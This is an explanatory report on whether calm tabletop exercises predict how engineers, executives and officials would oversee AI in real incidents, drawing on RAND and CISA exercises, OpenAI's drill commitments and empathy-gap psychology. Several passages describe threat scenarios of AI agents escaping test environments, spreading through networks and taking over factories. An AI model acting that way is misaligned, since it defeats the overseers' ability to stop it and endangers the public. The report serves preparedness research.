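# Whether calm tabletop exercises predict how humans oversee AI in real incidents

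## What is a tabletop exercise, and what could it predict?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people say how they would respond to an invented emergency, without carrying out any of the actions. Hospitals, health departments and IT teams hold them. AI companies and governments now use them to rehearse emergencies involving AI, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or software agents escaping their operators' control. The sessions produce plans, promises and lists of things to fix. How well these predict what people do in a real incident depends a good deal on what "predict" means.

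Suppose an engineer at an AI company is on call for an overnight run in which hundreds of AI agents work on a research task. A monitor reports that some of the agents are sending traffic to a server the task doesn't seem to need. The agents may be trying to get out of their test environment, or somebody may have written a bad logging rule. Stopping the run would throw away two days of another team's work. In an afternoon meeting about this scenario, with the head of safety present, the engineer says they would stop the run and investigate afterwards, and nobody objects.

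Three months later the same alert arrives at ten to three in the morning. It is the fifth that week, and the first four were false. The engineer's manager isn't answering the phone. The engineer may well stop the run anyway, but risked nothing by saying so in the afternoon exercise. Calm people also often misjudge what they would do when frightened or under strain, a tendency psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap.

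### How a session runs

The organisers first write a scenario that describes the emergency up to some invented moment, then assign roles. Often people play themselves. In the definition given in NIST's *tabletop materials*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, staff with duties under an IT plan meet in a classroom or in breakout groups and discuss what they would do. Other organisers give participants parts to play. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes AI exercises by the research organisation RAND in which ten to sixteen people act as members of the US National Security Council for two hours. The players represent the interests of the office they hold in the game, but needn't imitate anyone who has held it.

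A facilitator presents the scenario and puts problems to the group. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, the scenario stays fixed in the simplest exercises. In more advanced ones, the facilitator adds new information through a written message, a simulated phone call or a video. Organisers call these messages injects. In the engineer's case, an inject might report that a second monitor has flagged the same agents, or that a journalist has called the press office.

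Facilitators vary widely in how much they steer the discussion. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew on 31 exercises that they ran with US health departments between 2003 and 2006, each lasting two to eight hours. In some, the facilitator only introduced the outbreak and gave updates, while in others the facilitator led the whole discussion. In their experience, sessions drift without some pressure to decide. They recommend asking the group a concrete question, such as whether to close the schools now, limiting the time for discussion, and getting an answer before the exercise continues.

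Afterwards the players hold a "hot wash", an immediate discussion of what went well and badly, and the facilitators and evaluators hold their own debrief. Someone then writes an after-action report listing strengths, weaknesses and what should change. The US government's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), lays out this sequence and advises organisers to remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". That is sensible advice for getting people to talk, but it also removes the risk of blame, which is one of the things that makes the decision hard at work.

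In an operations-based exercise, people carry out their tasks, usually in real time. A drill tests a single function in a single organisation. A command-post exercise, which US doctrine calls a functional exercise, puts the people in charge at their usual posts and makes them coordinate under time pressure, though the ambulances or troops they send out are usually imaginary. A full-scale exercise involves many agencies and moves real people and equipment. For the AI company, a drill could consist of paging the on-call engineer without warning and timing how long it takes to halt a dummy run.

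In March 2017, health services in Manchester tested a new plan for distributing casualties in a tabletop exercise and an operations-based exercise, held a week apart. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes both. At the tabletop, 108 people, mostly commanders, talked through an incident with about 400 invented casualties. At the operations-based exercise, ambulance services had to allocate 187 simulated patients to hospitals with fixed capacities, and the hospitals received each patient's details in real time so that staff could practise sorting the patients.

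Skryabina and colleagues explain that organisers of tabletop exercises keep the pressure low so that people can learn, and compress time so that one session can cover many aspects of a response. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues report, about a week of the crisis passes between the first and second turns. A group can therefore get from the first alert to the international negotiations in a morning, but participants don't experience the delays in between, such as waiting overnight for a call back.

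Some problems can't surface under these conditions. Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, use the engineering idea of a failure mode, a particular way that part of a system can break. A discussion won't reveal that vehicles break down, because it sends none out. Less obviously, if the planner writes a clear scenario that leaves out the confusing information of a real incident, the exercise can't show that a false report might mislead the person in command. The engineer with four false alarms in a week faces that kind of confusing information.

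### What "it predicts" can mean

People who say that an exercise predicts the real response may mean that participants will make the same choices in a real incident. For example, an engineer who said "stop the run" in the exercise would stop the run in the incident. To check this, a researcher needs a record of what each person said in the exercise and what the same person later did in a comparable situation.

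The standard measure is predictive validity, which is how closely the results of a test or exercise match the later outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose forty engineers each say privately, in an exercise, what they would do about the suspicious traffic. Thirty say they would stop the run and ten would let it continue. Over the next year, all forty face a real alert of that kind. Eighteen of the thirty who said "stop" do stop the run, as does one of the ten who said "continue". The exercise overstated how often people would act, since twelve of the thirty didn't do what they had said. It still had some predictive validity, because engineers who had said "stop" were six times as likely to stop as those who had said "continue" (60% against 10%). The correlation between what the engineers said and what they did is about 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

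If instead fifteen of the thirty and five of the ten stopped, that would be half of each group, and the correlation would be zero. A manager choosing whom to put on the night shift would learn nothing from the answers.

In an ordinary tabletop, the group usually settles on one collective answer, and if everyone agrees to stop the run, there is no variation to compare with later conduct. Jackson and McKay similarly argue that one exercise gives roughly one observation of a whole organisation, and that failures that happen only some of the time will often not occur during it.

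Others may say an exercise "predicts" when they mean that it reveals weaknesses that would matter in a real incident. For example, a participant may ask who has permission to halt another team's run at night, and find that nobody knows. If the company doesn't fix this, it will hinder the engineer during a real incident, however firm the engineer's intentions. Discussion can be quite good at finding such gaps. In the health exercises, plans for extra hospital capacity failed under modest questioning, and one participant told Dausey and colleagues that they had the pop-up tents and beds but "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them".

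Checking this claim means comparing the weaknesses found in the exercise with those found in the real event. This is harder than it sounds because organisers plant some of the failures themselves. Jackson and McKay note that an inject announcing that the phones are down gives no information about how likely the phones are to fail. It may still show whether people can think of a way round the problem.

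Fixing a problem that an exercise reveals can also make the exercise look like a bad forecast, because the predicted failure may then never happen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) gives an example from wargaming, a relative of the tabletop in which the players' decisions change the course of events, usually against an opponent. In 1905, Major General Grierson ran a wargame on a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34, and France was beaten before Britain could help. The planners then reworked the crossing, which the handbook partly credits for the army's timely arrival in 1914. The handbook was written to promote wargaming, so it may overstate the benefit. But if its account is right, the game was a very useful forecast, even though checking only whether the delay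 came true would have scored it as a bad one.

The remaining claim is that people who took part will respond better than they otherwise would have. They know the plan, they have met the person in the security team whose help they'll need, and the situation isn't entirely new to them. This could be true even if they make none of the choices they announced in the exercise. Testing the claim calls for comparing them with similar people who did not take part. Skryabina and colleagues found little evidence of this kind for health services, largely because mass-casualty incidents are rare and nobody can schedule them.

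A result about one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others. If hospitals that hold exercises treat casualties faster, that is a good reason to hold exercises, but it gives a regulator no grounds for believing that a company which said in March that it would withdraw a dangerous model will do so in September. The aims can also conflict. When participants outline a bad response in a training session, a good facilitator pauses and helps them rethink it. Dausey and colleagues point out that the same help spoils an evaluation, because the group may then choose something it would not have chosen alone. They had first assumed that a single exercise could train people, build relationships and evaluate preparedness, but came to think that organisers must choose which matters most.

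### What organisers want, and what others make of it

Most organisers run tabletop exercises for purposes other than predicting people's choices. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* lists purposes that include teaching people their roles, getting organisations to talk to one another and finding areas for improvement. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which questions their players struggled with, and which capabilities and ready-made plans the players wished they had. Bae (2020), in *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?*, concedes that wargames may not predict the future but argues that good ones prepare people for it.

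This modesty is reasonable, but it still matters whether exercises predict real events. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2019) reports wide agreement among gamers that war games are "not predictive", but observes that most games are about the future anyway, so the predictive value of what people learn from them is critical. A lesson is useless if it doesn't hold in the real event. The US doctrine also lists assessing and validating plans and capabilities among the purposes of an exercise, and validating a plan means predicting that it will work.

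People who weren't in the room often treat a tabletop exercise as a prediction of how a real incident would go. The UK government's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2025) says nobody can consider preparations reliable until an exercise has shown that they are workable. The health service in England requires its hospitals to hold a tabletop every year, and a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years. AI governance is starting to use exercises too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is an index that grades arrangements for managing AI risk, and one of its signs of response capacity is whether emergency exercises with AI scenarios have taken place since 2024. This criterion doesn't cover what the players decided, or whether anybody fixed the problems they found.

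Older UK government guidance on business continuity warns of "false confidence" in a written plan and recommends exercises to counter it. Exercising a plan is better than not checking it at all, but Jackson and McKay observe that people cite completed exercises as a demonstration of preparedness when it is often unclear "exactly what" an exercise has demonstrated. A tabletop that ends in agreement can also produce false confidence.

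### Who oversees an AI system

Here, an overseer is anyone with the duty or authority to watch an AI system and to restrict or stop it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies an engineering method for analysing hazards and lists senior company leaders, regulators, incident-reporting hubs and the firms that supply computing power among those who may be able to affect the outcome of a serious incident. To compare what overseers say they would do with what they do, this report divides them into three groups with different jobs.

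Operational staff include the on-call engineer, the security team and whoever reads the monitoring alerts. They decide whether a signal is real, whether to pause a run or cut off an agent's access, and whether to wake somebody. Their counterparts at a computing provider may have to decide whether to suspend hardware that a runaway model needs to spread. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as one of several emergency measures. Operational staff work with little time and partial information, and they are held responsible if they overreact or fail to act.

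Company leaders decide whether to restrict or withdraw a model that customers are paying for, whether to call in outside experts, and what to tell the government. California's Senate Bill 53 now affects the last decision. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the law counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. Someone still has to decide whether a model's odd behaviour is such an incident, and that person may be weighing a product launch at the same time.

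Regulators, ministers and other officials decide when a run of incidents has become a national crisis and whether to act against a developer. They may have to rely largely on the developer's word. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that officials got stuck on these points in a scenario where the state had backed and funded the company at fault.

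A tabletop exercise resembles some of the three jobs more closely than others. Ministers in a real crisis spend much of their time in meetings, hearing briefings and arguing over options, so an exercise imitates their work fairly well even when it leaves out the fear and the political consequences. The engineer makes the real decision alone at a keyboard, but the exercise replaces that whole task with a conversation about it.

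## What do AI tabletop exercises rehearse?

Most of the AI exercises that organisers have described publicly rehearse the work of ministers and their advisers. What AI companies rehearse among themselves is much less clear, although OpenAI promised regular drills in 2023 and has told the press that it runs exercises.

### A national champion in trouble

RAND Europe ran three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. At each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a cabinet. Shamir and colleagues published the findings in July 2026.

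In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the first turn, the government had some leverage because a single company controlled the model and could, for instance, close suspicious accounts. In the second turn, a competitor appeared with an equally capable model that had few safety constraints. This model was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. The government lost its leverage because no company could switch the new model off.

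The officials had no agreed trigger for treating a series of AI-enabled attacks as a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Governments face cyberattacks every day, and someone has to decide at what speed or scale the attacks become a crisis. The officials' priorities for future preparation included agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance.

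A trigger of this kind might require the crisis committee to meet and the developer to hand over its usage records if attacks using one model disrupt three hospitals within two days. That would settle one argument beforehand, but it would depend on facts that the officials in the exercise didn't have. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't work out what to protect first. The officials also had no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT themselves and relied on risk assessments from its developer, which had an interest in the results. If the trigger had been based on what the model could do, ministers would have had to ask the developer whether the model had met it.

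This is fairly convincing evidence of a gap, since the triggers are also missing outside the exercise. A year earlier, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both studies, so the findings are not fully independent.

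The sessions are weaker evidence about delay, because a tabletop exercise is a discussion and it isn't surprising that participants spent time talking. None of the groups had a threshold for acting, and a group with one might have moved faster or argued about whether it applied. Real ministers might act sooner because hospitals are calling them, or later because they are in different cities and many haven't read the briefing. RAND could test part of this cheaply by running the FlowGPT scenario again and giving half the groups a threshold.

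The officials also had to decide how to treat FlowGPT's developer. Acting against it meant admitting that the government had failed to govern its own project, and accepting the political and economic damage from opposing a company it had invested in. The exercise usefully exposed this conflict. But the players were officials acting as ministers, and none of them would lose a seat or a budget by choosing the tough option, so their recommendations are poor evidence of what a minister would do.

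Some of the other results are more practical, and a government could act on most of them without assuming anything about how its ministers behave under pressure. Participants found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. They disagreed over whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or much more widely, including with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants also wanted governments to use public funding and procurement to get developers to share information with them in a structured way.

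### An attack with no known attacker

The American exercise by Smith and colleagues, called Robot Insurgency, concerned AI that had escaped human control. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players learn that a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players must recommend a response and ways to prevent another attack. A week later in the scenario, they learn that the attackers are autonomous AI agents, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

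The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks. Because a government can hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, the players also looked for measures that made sense in every case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

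Anyone using this to predict a real National Security Council's decisions would also need to know whom its members will suspect in the first few hours, when the evidence is thin. The players added that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. They may be right, but they were calm when they guessed how they would act under threat, and the hot-cold empathy gap can distort such guesses.

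The exercise's more reliable result is a list of things the government couldn't do. In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines but said the government's ability to do so was poor. They asked which systems they could switch off separately and which infrastructure to unplug first. With nothing better to use, they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which names whole industries. Once they knew about the rogue agents, every group wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

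Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. One run had only officials, and another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. What a junior analyst says while playing a cabinet secretary isn't a sample of how cabinet secretaries behave. Smith and colleagues don't report whether the officials chose differently from the analysts.

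The organisers also supplied some of the options. Players discussed courses of action that their imaginary staffs presented to them, and the researchers slightly adjusted the scenario and these options between runs. This is sensible if the aim is a better discussion, but it means that four groups choosing the same option is weaker evidence than if they had thought of it unprompted.

### Learning whom to call

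The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another American simulation, held alongside a technology symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers including China. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a leading AI lab, which is closer to the situation of the engineer with the suspicious traffic. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

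The teams had to decide how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the problem. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anybody could write a plan to cover all the possible threats. Unlike a clear scenario, the simulation left participants unsure whether anything had gone wrong at the lab. But the organisers had just introduced them to the institute's research on AI risks, including system failures, which probably made them quicker to suspect an AI than an official who gets a puzzling call on a normal workday without such a briefing.

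The first joint exercise between the US government and the AI industry, in June 2024, helped each side learn whom to contact on the other when an AI incident happens, according to Clayton Romans, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts from governments and companies, including Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia working through a cyberattack involving an AI system. A partnership run from within CISA hosted the exercise, and the agency did not disclose the scenario at the time.

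CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* also covers a second exercise, in which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. Contacts and draft playbooks are useful even if none of the participants can predict how they would act. But in a real incident, a company still has to decide whether to call its contacts, and its lawyers may object. An exercise about a shared attacker does little to test that decision.

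Some events with "AI tabletop" in the name have little to do with overseeing AI. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026 with 14 senior security executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It was meant to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. An index that counts every exercise with an AI scenario could include it as preparation for an AI emergency.

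### What companies rehearse

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The executives reportedly expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with a swarm of agents escaping from a company's test environment, or with criminals finding new uses for a public model. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

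Curi describes sessions about political questions. The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI, that an ageing Congress might be out of its depth, and that slowing the construction of data centres could hurt a fragile economy. They focus mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can shape the laws that follow a disaster. Company leaders will face these questions, but Curi doesn't describe anyone rehearsing earlier decisions, such as whether to withdraw a model while customers are still using it and the cause of the incident is uncertain.

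Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that companies use the exercises as a form of lobbying, to tell Congress a story they want it to hear, much as security vendors have publicised invented cyber disasters for thirty years. "The Day After" was a 1983 television film about nuclear war. In the early 1990s RAND borrowed the title for an exercise format, which it still uses in its European and American AI sessions. One RAND scenario, published in 1996, had Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

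One scenario doesn't establish a pattern, and organisers often choose scenarios to provoke discussion, regardless of how likely they are. Lawson knows about the companies' sessions only from Axios's reporting. Still, Curi's reporting supports the point about the audience. An exercise can both serve lobbying and prepare people, but executives who want a persuasive story for Congress have little reason to record a breakdown in their own chain of command.

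Anthropic declined to comment to Curi. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company holds preparedness exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which matches the definition of a tabletop exercise. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI doesn't regard those scenarios as inevitable. The spokesperson didn't say how often the exercises happen, whether the people who could stop a model take part, or what the company has changed as a result.

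OpenAI once made a more definite commitment to drills. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would handle catastrophic risks from its models, and created a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The group was to call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-developing emergencies and help the company find the right default responses to foreseeable situations. They were also supposed to cover how to test those responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

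In an unusually frank admission for a company policy, OpenAI accepted that commercial pressure or office habits might stop people from following the plan in a real emergency, and that practice should include such pressure. Ordinary tabletop exercises leave out most of that pressure. The promise wasn't firm, though, because the yearly minimum was a recommendation and, as with the other accountability measures, OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision, which the board could overrule.

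Sixteen months later, OpenAI decided to "deprioritize safety drills", according to the list of changes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It explained that it was shifting to continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work, which it called a more durable approach. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it had held any drills by then. Three months after the change, Somani and colleagues recommended that AI developers hold regular training exercises to check that their escalation procedures work.

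OpenAI's choice has some merit. A company that releases models every few weeks needs to test its safeguards continually, and a drill from last spring is little evidence of how a monitor installed in the autumn will work. Red-teaming can also include people. The 2025 framework's examples of evidence for a safeguard include studies showing that suitably expert users reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Such a study would be much closer to the engineer's task than any meeting-room discussion, because it would record what people did with a warning.

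But OpenAI gives attacking its safeguards only as an example of what it might do, not as a commitment. Such attacks mostly show whether a monitor raises the alarm or a filter blocks a request, not whether a vice-president woken at night will agree to take down a product. The earlier promise of drills was at least aimed at that decision.

OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, which describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The plan contains procedures for judging whether an event is a safety incident, rating its severity and notifying the right teams. Response teams then investigate, contain the problem and work out whether the law requires a report, and they may hold a review afterwards if one is needed. The framework's section on incidents doesn't mention rehearsing any of this. OpenAI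 probably does some rehearsal, given what its spokesperson told Axios, but an outsider can't tell whether it uses this plan.

### What the published accounts leave out

The published accounts don't record what each participant said they would do, so nobody can compare that with what they later did. In RAND's American exercise, notetakers recorded the discussion and analysts looked for common themes. The resulting account refers to groups such as "participants in all exercises" or "some participants", and doesn't report votes or individual choices. A reader can't tell whether the person who wanted to isolate a data centre was a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst, or how many people disagreed.

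*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), also in the RAND series, uses the same format of key issues, capabilities and playbooks. RAND's summary of the European sessions lists issues and priorities but not what any group decided about FlowGPT. The Institute for Security and Technology's account omits even the number of participants and the length of the simulation.

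The organisers were looking for ideas and gaps, and themes are enough for that. Officials may also speak more freely when nobody will quote them. Exercises in other fields seem to do no better. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a review of published research, found only three papers on assessing the participants and six on evaluating the exercise itself. A complete record is easy to get when a language model plays all the parts, as in an AI-incident exercise in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), but it contains the model's answers rather than people's.

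Better notes would solve only part of the problem. Most of the analysts who played cabinet secretaries will never hold that office, so what they said can't be compared with what they later do. But some of the officials who took part in Germany, the Netherlands or France may well be advising ministers when a real system like FlowGPT appears, and RAND could have asked each of them to write down a recommendation before the discussion began.

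For now, a real crisis could test only the forecasts about groups. If criminals misuse a model on a large scale, investigators could measure how many hours a government spends arguing about whether it has a national crisis. If it's unclear who launched a cyberattack, they could check whether American officials' preferred response changes with the suspect, as it did in Robot Insurgency. Investigators would learn something about how governments work, but not whether a particular official, or the engineer on the night shift, does what they said they would.

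## Can calm people foresee what they will do under strong feeling?

In experiments, calm people often misjudge what they will do under a strong feeling, even one they know well. Daily smokers underestimate their next craving. Students agree to tell a joke in front of their class, then back out. It's less clear that the engineer with the suspicious traffic would make the same mistake, because nobody in these experiments was watching an AI system, and the feelings were mostly craving, pain, tiredness and embarrassment.

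### What a strong feeling does to a decision

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein calls hunger, thirst, craving, pain, moods and emotions "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and they change how much a person wants other things. Someone in pain wants a painkiller more, and someone frightened wants to get away. These effects are useful at moderate strength. Parents of children who can't feel pain, for example, have to watch them constantly.

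As the feeling gets stronger, people's attention narrows to whatever would relieve it, and they value everything else less. They also become impatient, but only for that kind of relief. A hungry person may choose a snack now over a better meal later, but is probably as patient as anybody else about money. Strong feelings also make people more selfish. A friend told Loewenstein about a transatlantic flight that suddenly dived. Only about half the oxygen masks dropped, and the passengers struggled over them. Loewenstein thinks people who grabbed the mask of a neighbour's child probably knew they were violating their own moral code.

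On this account, people can keep their view of what they ought to do and still act against it. The stronger the feeling, the further they stray. Someone slightly sleepy may sensibly go home early, while someone sleepier turns off the alarm and misses a morning's work. At the extreme, people hardly decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

A calm person may know all this and still underestimate it, because people remember strong feelings differently from pictures or words. They can call up a tune or a face at will, but rarely a pain. Loewenstein cites a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley in which 59% of people could recall something of how a past pain had felt, the other 41% could recall nothing of it, and nobody felt the pain again. Similarly, the engineer may remember that last month's night shift was the most tiring of the year without feeling any of the tiredness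 that made it hard to think.

Loewenstein doubts that experience does much to correct this. In a 1984 study that he describes, most of the pregnant women said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia, but most changed their minds once labour began. None changed her mind before labour, and women who had given birth before reversed their decision too. Some of them may have learned only on the day that this labour was worse than the last, so not every reversal was necessarily a bad forecast. In Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), a page about a podcast interview, he still says of these swings between calm and strong feeling that "it just seems we don't learn about this".

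### Forecasts about oneself

Smokers make good subjects because they have often experienced craving. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) assigned 98 smokers to three groups. Two groups, one craving a cigarette and the other not, predicted how much they would value smoking at a later session, when they would be craving. The third group attended only a high-craving session, as a comparison.

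The researchers measured craving by asking smokers how much money they would need to wait another five minutes before smoking. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?*, a press release about the study, nearly half of the smokers who made their predictions while calm later asked for more than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of those who made them while craving. Cancer Research UK's *smokers underestimate nicotine cravings* (2008) adds that everyone in the study smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, so the calm smokers were already familiar with craving.

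This is a fairly clean test because both groups were predicting the same kind of session and differed mainly in how they felt at the time. But a quarter of the craving smokers also guessed too low, so calmness can't explain all the low guesses in the calm group. Calm smokers predicted less accurately on average, but slightly more than half of them asked for no more than they had predicted.

Embarrassment is more relevant to office work than nicotine craving is. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, offered 61 students $2 to stand in front of their class five days later and try to make it laugh. Of the 30 who answered in an ordinary mood, ten agreed. When the researchers asked again just before the performance, six of those ten backed out, and none of the 20 who had declined changed their minds.

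The result is useful here because the same people answered twice. Four of the ten who had said yes went through with it, and none of the twenty who had said no did. The correlation between what students said and what they did, calculated as for the forty invented engineers, is about 0.55. The calm answers badly overstated how many students would perform, but they did identify the students who might. Because only six people changed their minds, the exact figure is not reliable.

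The other 31 students watched 82 seconds of the horror film *The Shining* before answering the first time. Only two agreed to perform in five days' time, and neither was willing when the day came. The film had nothing to do with telling jokes, so Van Boven and colleagues argue that being frightened had helped the students anticipate how nervous they would feel. The other group saw the same clip after answering, and more of them performed, which suggests that giving an early answer itself affects the later decision. Saying yes may have made a few students braver, or saying no may have made it easier for others to decline again.

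In a second experiment, students had to decide whether to dance alone in front of the class for three minutes to James Brown's "Sex Machine", again for $2. Two of 61 agreed when the offer was real, and 17 of 52 said they would when it was hypothetical. On average, students wanted about $33 for a real performance and under $9 for a hypothetical one. Students who had first watched a frightening or infuriating film clip gave more realistic answers: 12% said they would dance for $2, and their average price was $17. The clips therefore closed about a third of the gap in price and more than two thirds of the gap in willingness.

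Making people feel more confident made them more likely to say they would perform. Of 24 people about to exercise at a university gym, half said they would dance in front of an audience for $5. Of another 24 who had just finished exercising, 19 said they would. None of them had to dance, so it is only a reasonable guess that the second group's forecasts were worse.

This research has weak points. Van Boven and colleagues didn't check that the films and the exercise had produced the intended feelings, because asking people about an emotion can weaken its effect. In a follow-up study, frightened students were less willing than others to dance but about as willing to do a dull typing job. The researchers expected this pattern, but the difference in willingness to dance fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

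A 1980 result from the psychologist Steven Sherman is harder to reconcile with this research. He found that people underestimated their willingness to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Van Boven and colleagues reply that singing to a stranger on the phone is less embarrassing than facing an audience, and that Sherman's subjects were doing a favour instead of earning money. Both explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the results were known. These differences also matter for the engineer, who would stop the run alone at a keyboard and as part of the job. Those conditions may be closer to Sherman's phone call than to a dance.

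### Forecasts about other people

Many people who rely on a tabletop exercise are predicting what someone else will do. For example, a safety manager writes a procedure for the night shift, or a regulator reads a company's promise to withdraw a dangerous model. To study such predictions, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, asked students to perform a mime, or to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak", for $5. Half of each class faced an offer that could be real, while the other half only imagined it. Everyone also estimated how willing the people with the real offer would be to perform.

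The table puts these results (the last two rows) beside those from the 2012 paper.

| Performance | Calm people who said they would do it | People who agreed when the offer was real | Calm people's forecast for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a joke, $2 | 33% | 13% | not asked |
| Dancing for three minutes, $2 | 33% | 3% | not asked |
| Miming, $5 | 31% | 15% | 43% |
| Dancing for one minute, $5 | 31% | 8% | 36% |

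The 2005 experiments had 174 and 270 students, so they are the stronger evidence that calm people overrate their own courage. The same team did all of this work, mostly in university classrooms, so another similar experiment from them would add less than a replication by other researchers with other kinds of people.

The students overrated other people's courage even more than their own. Those who faced the real offer also overestimated it, predicting that 39% of their fellow students would agree to mime when 15% did. Van Boven and colleagues attribute this to two compounding errors. People first ask themselves what they would do, and get that wrong. They then adjust for how they think others differ, and they tend to believe that other people mind embarrassment less than they do.

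People do seem to start from themselves when they imagine someone else's situation. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which students read about hikers who had gone without food for days in Alaska, and 79% mentioned imagining themselves in the hikers' place. In another study, students read about a man with testicular cancer or a woman whose baby nearly died at birth. About half named something similar in their own lives, such as a bad case of flu or anger at a professor over unfair grading.

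A minister who has never handled an escaped AI agent will have to predict their own reaction from some other experience, such as a cyberattack or a bank failure. That experience may be a good guide to how the meetings will go but a poor guide to how afraid they will feel. A manager who has confidently said "I would stop the run" will probably expect the engineer to stop it too, even though the engineer has to do so at night and with less authority.

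The dancing experiment may also show what changes when the choice is real. Students facing a real performance reported thinking less about the $5, but not much more about the audience. If something similar happens on the night shift, the engineer might worry about angry colleagues no more than they had expected, but almost stop thinking about where the agents are sending their traffic.

### Looking back on a bad night

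People write the after-action report on an incident once they are calm again, and by then they may no longer understand why somebody acted badly. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2006) found in three experiments that people's explanations of past behaviour depend on how they feel when explaining it. Nordgren's doctoral thesis, *Thinking About Feeling* (2007), describes the experiments in full.

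In the first, 78 Amsterdam students did a tiring memory task for twenty minutes, for ten minutes or not at all. They then read about a student who had studied less than planned and blamed fatigue. On a seven-point scale, the most tired group rated fatigue's influence at 5.5 on average, the moderately tired group at 4.8 and the fresh group at 4.0. The fresh students put more of the blame on weak discipline, motivation and willpower.

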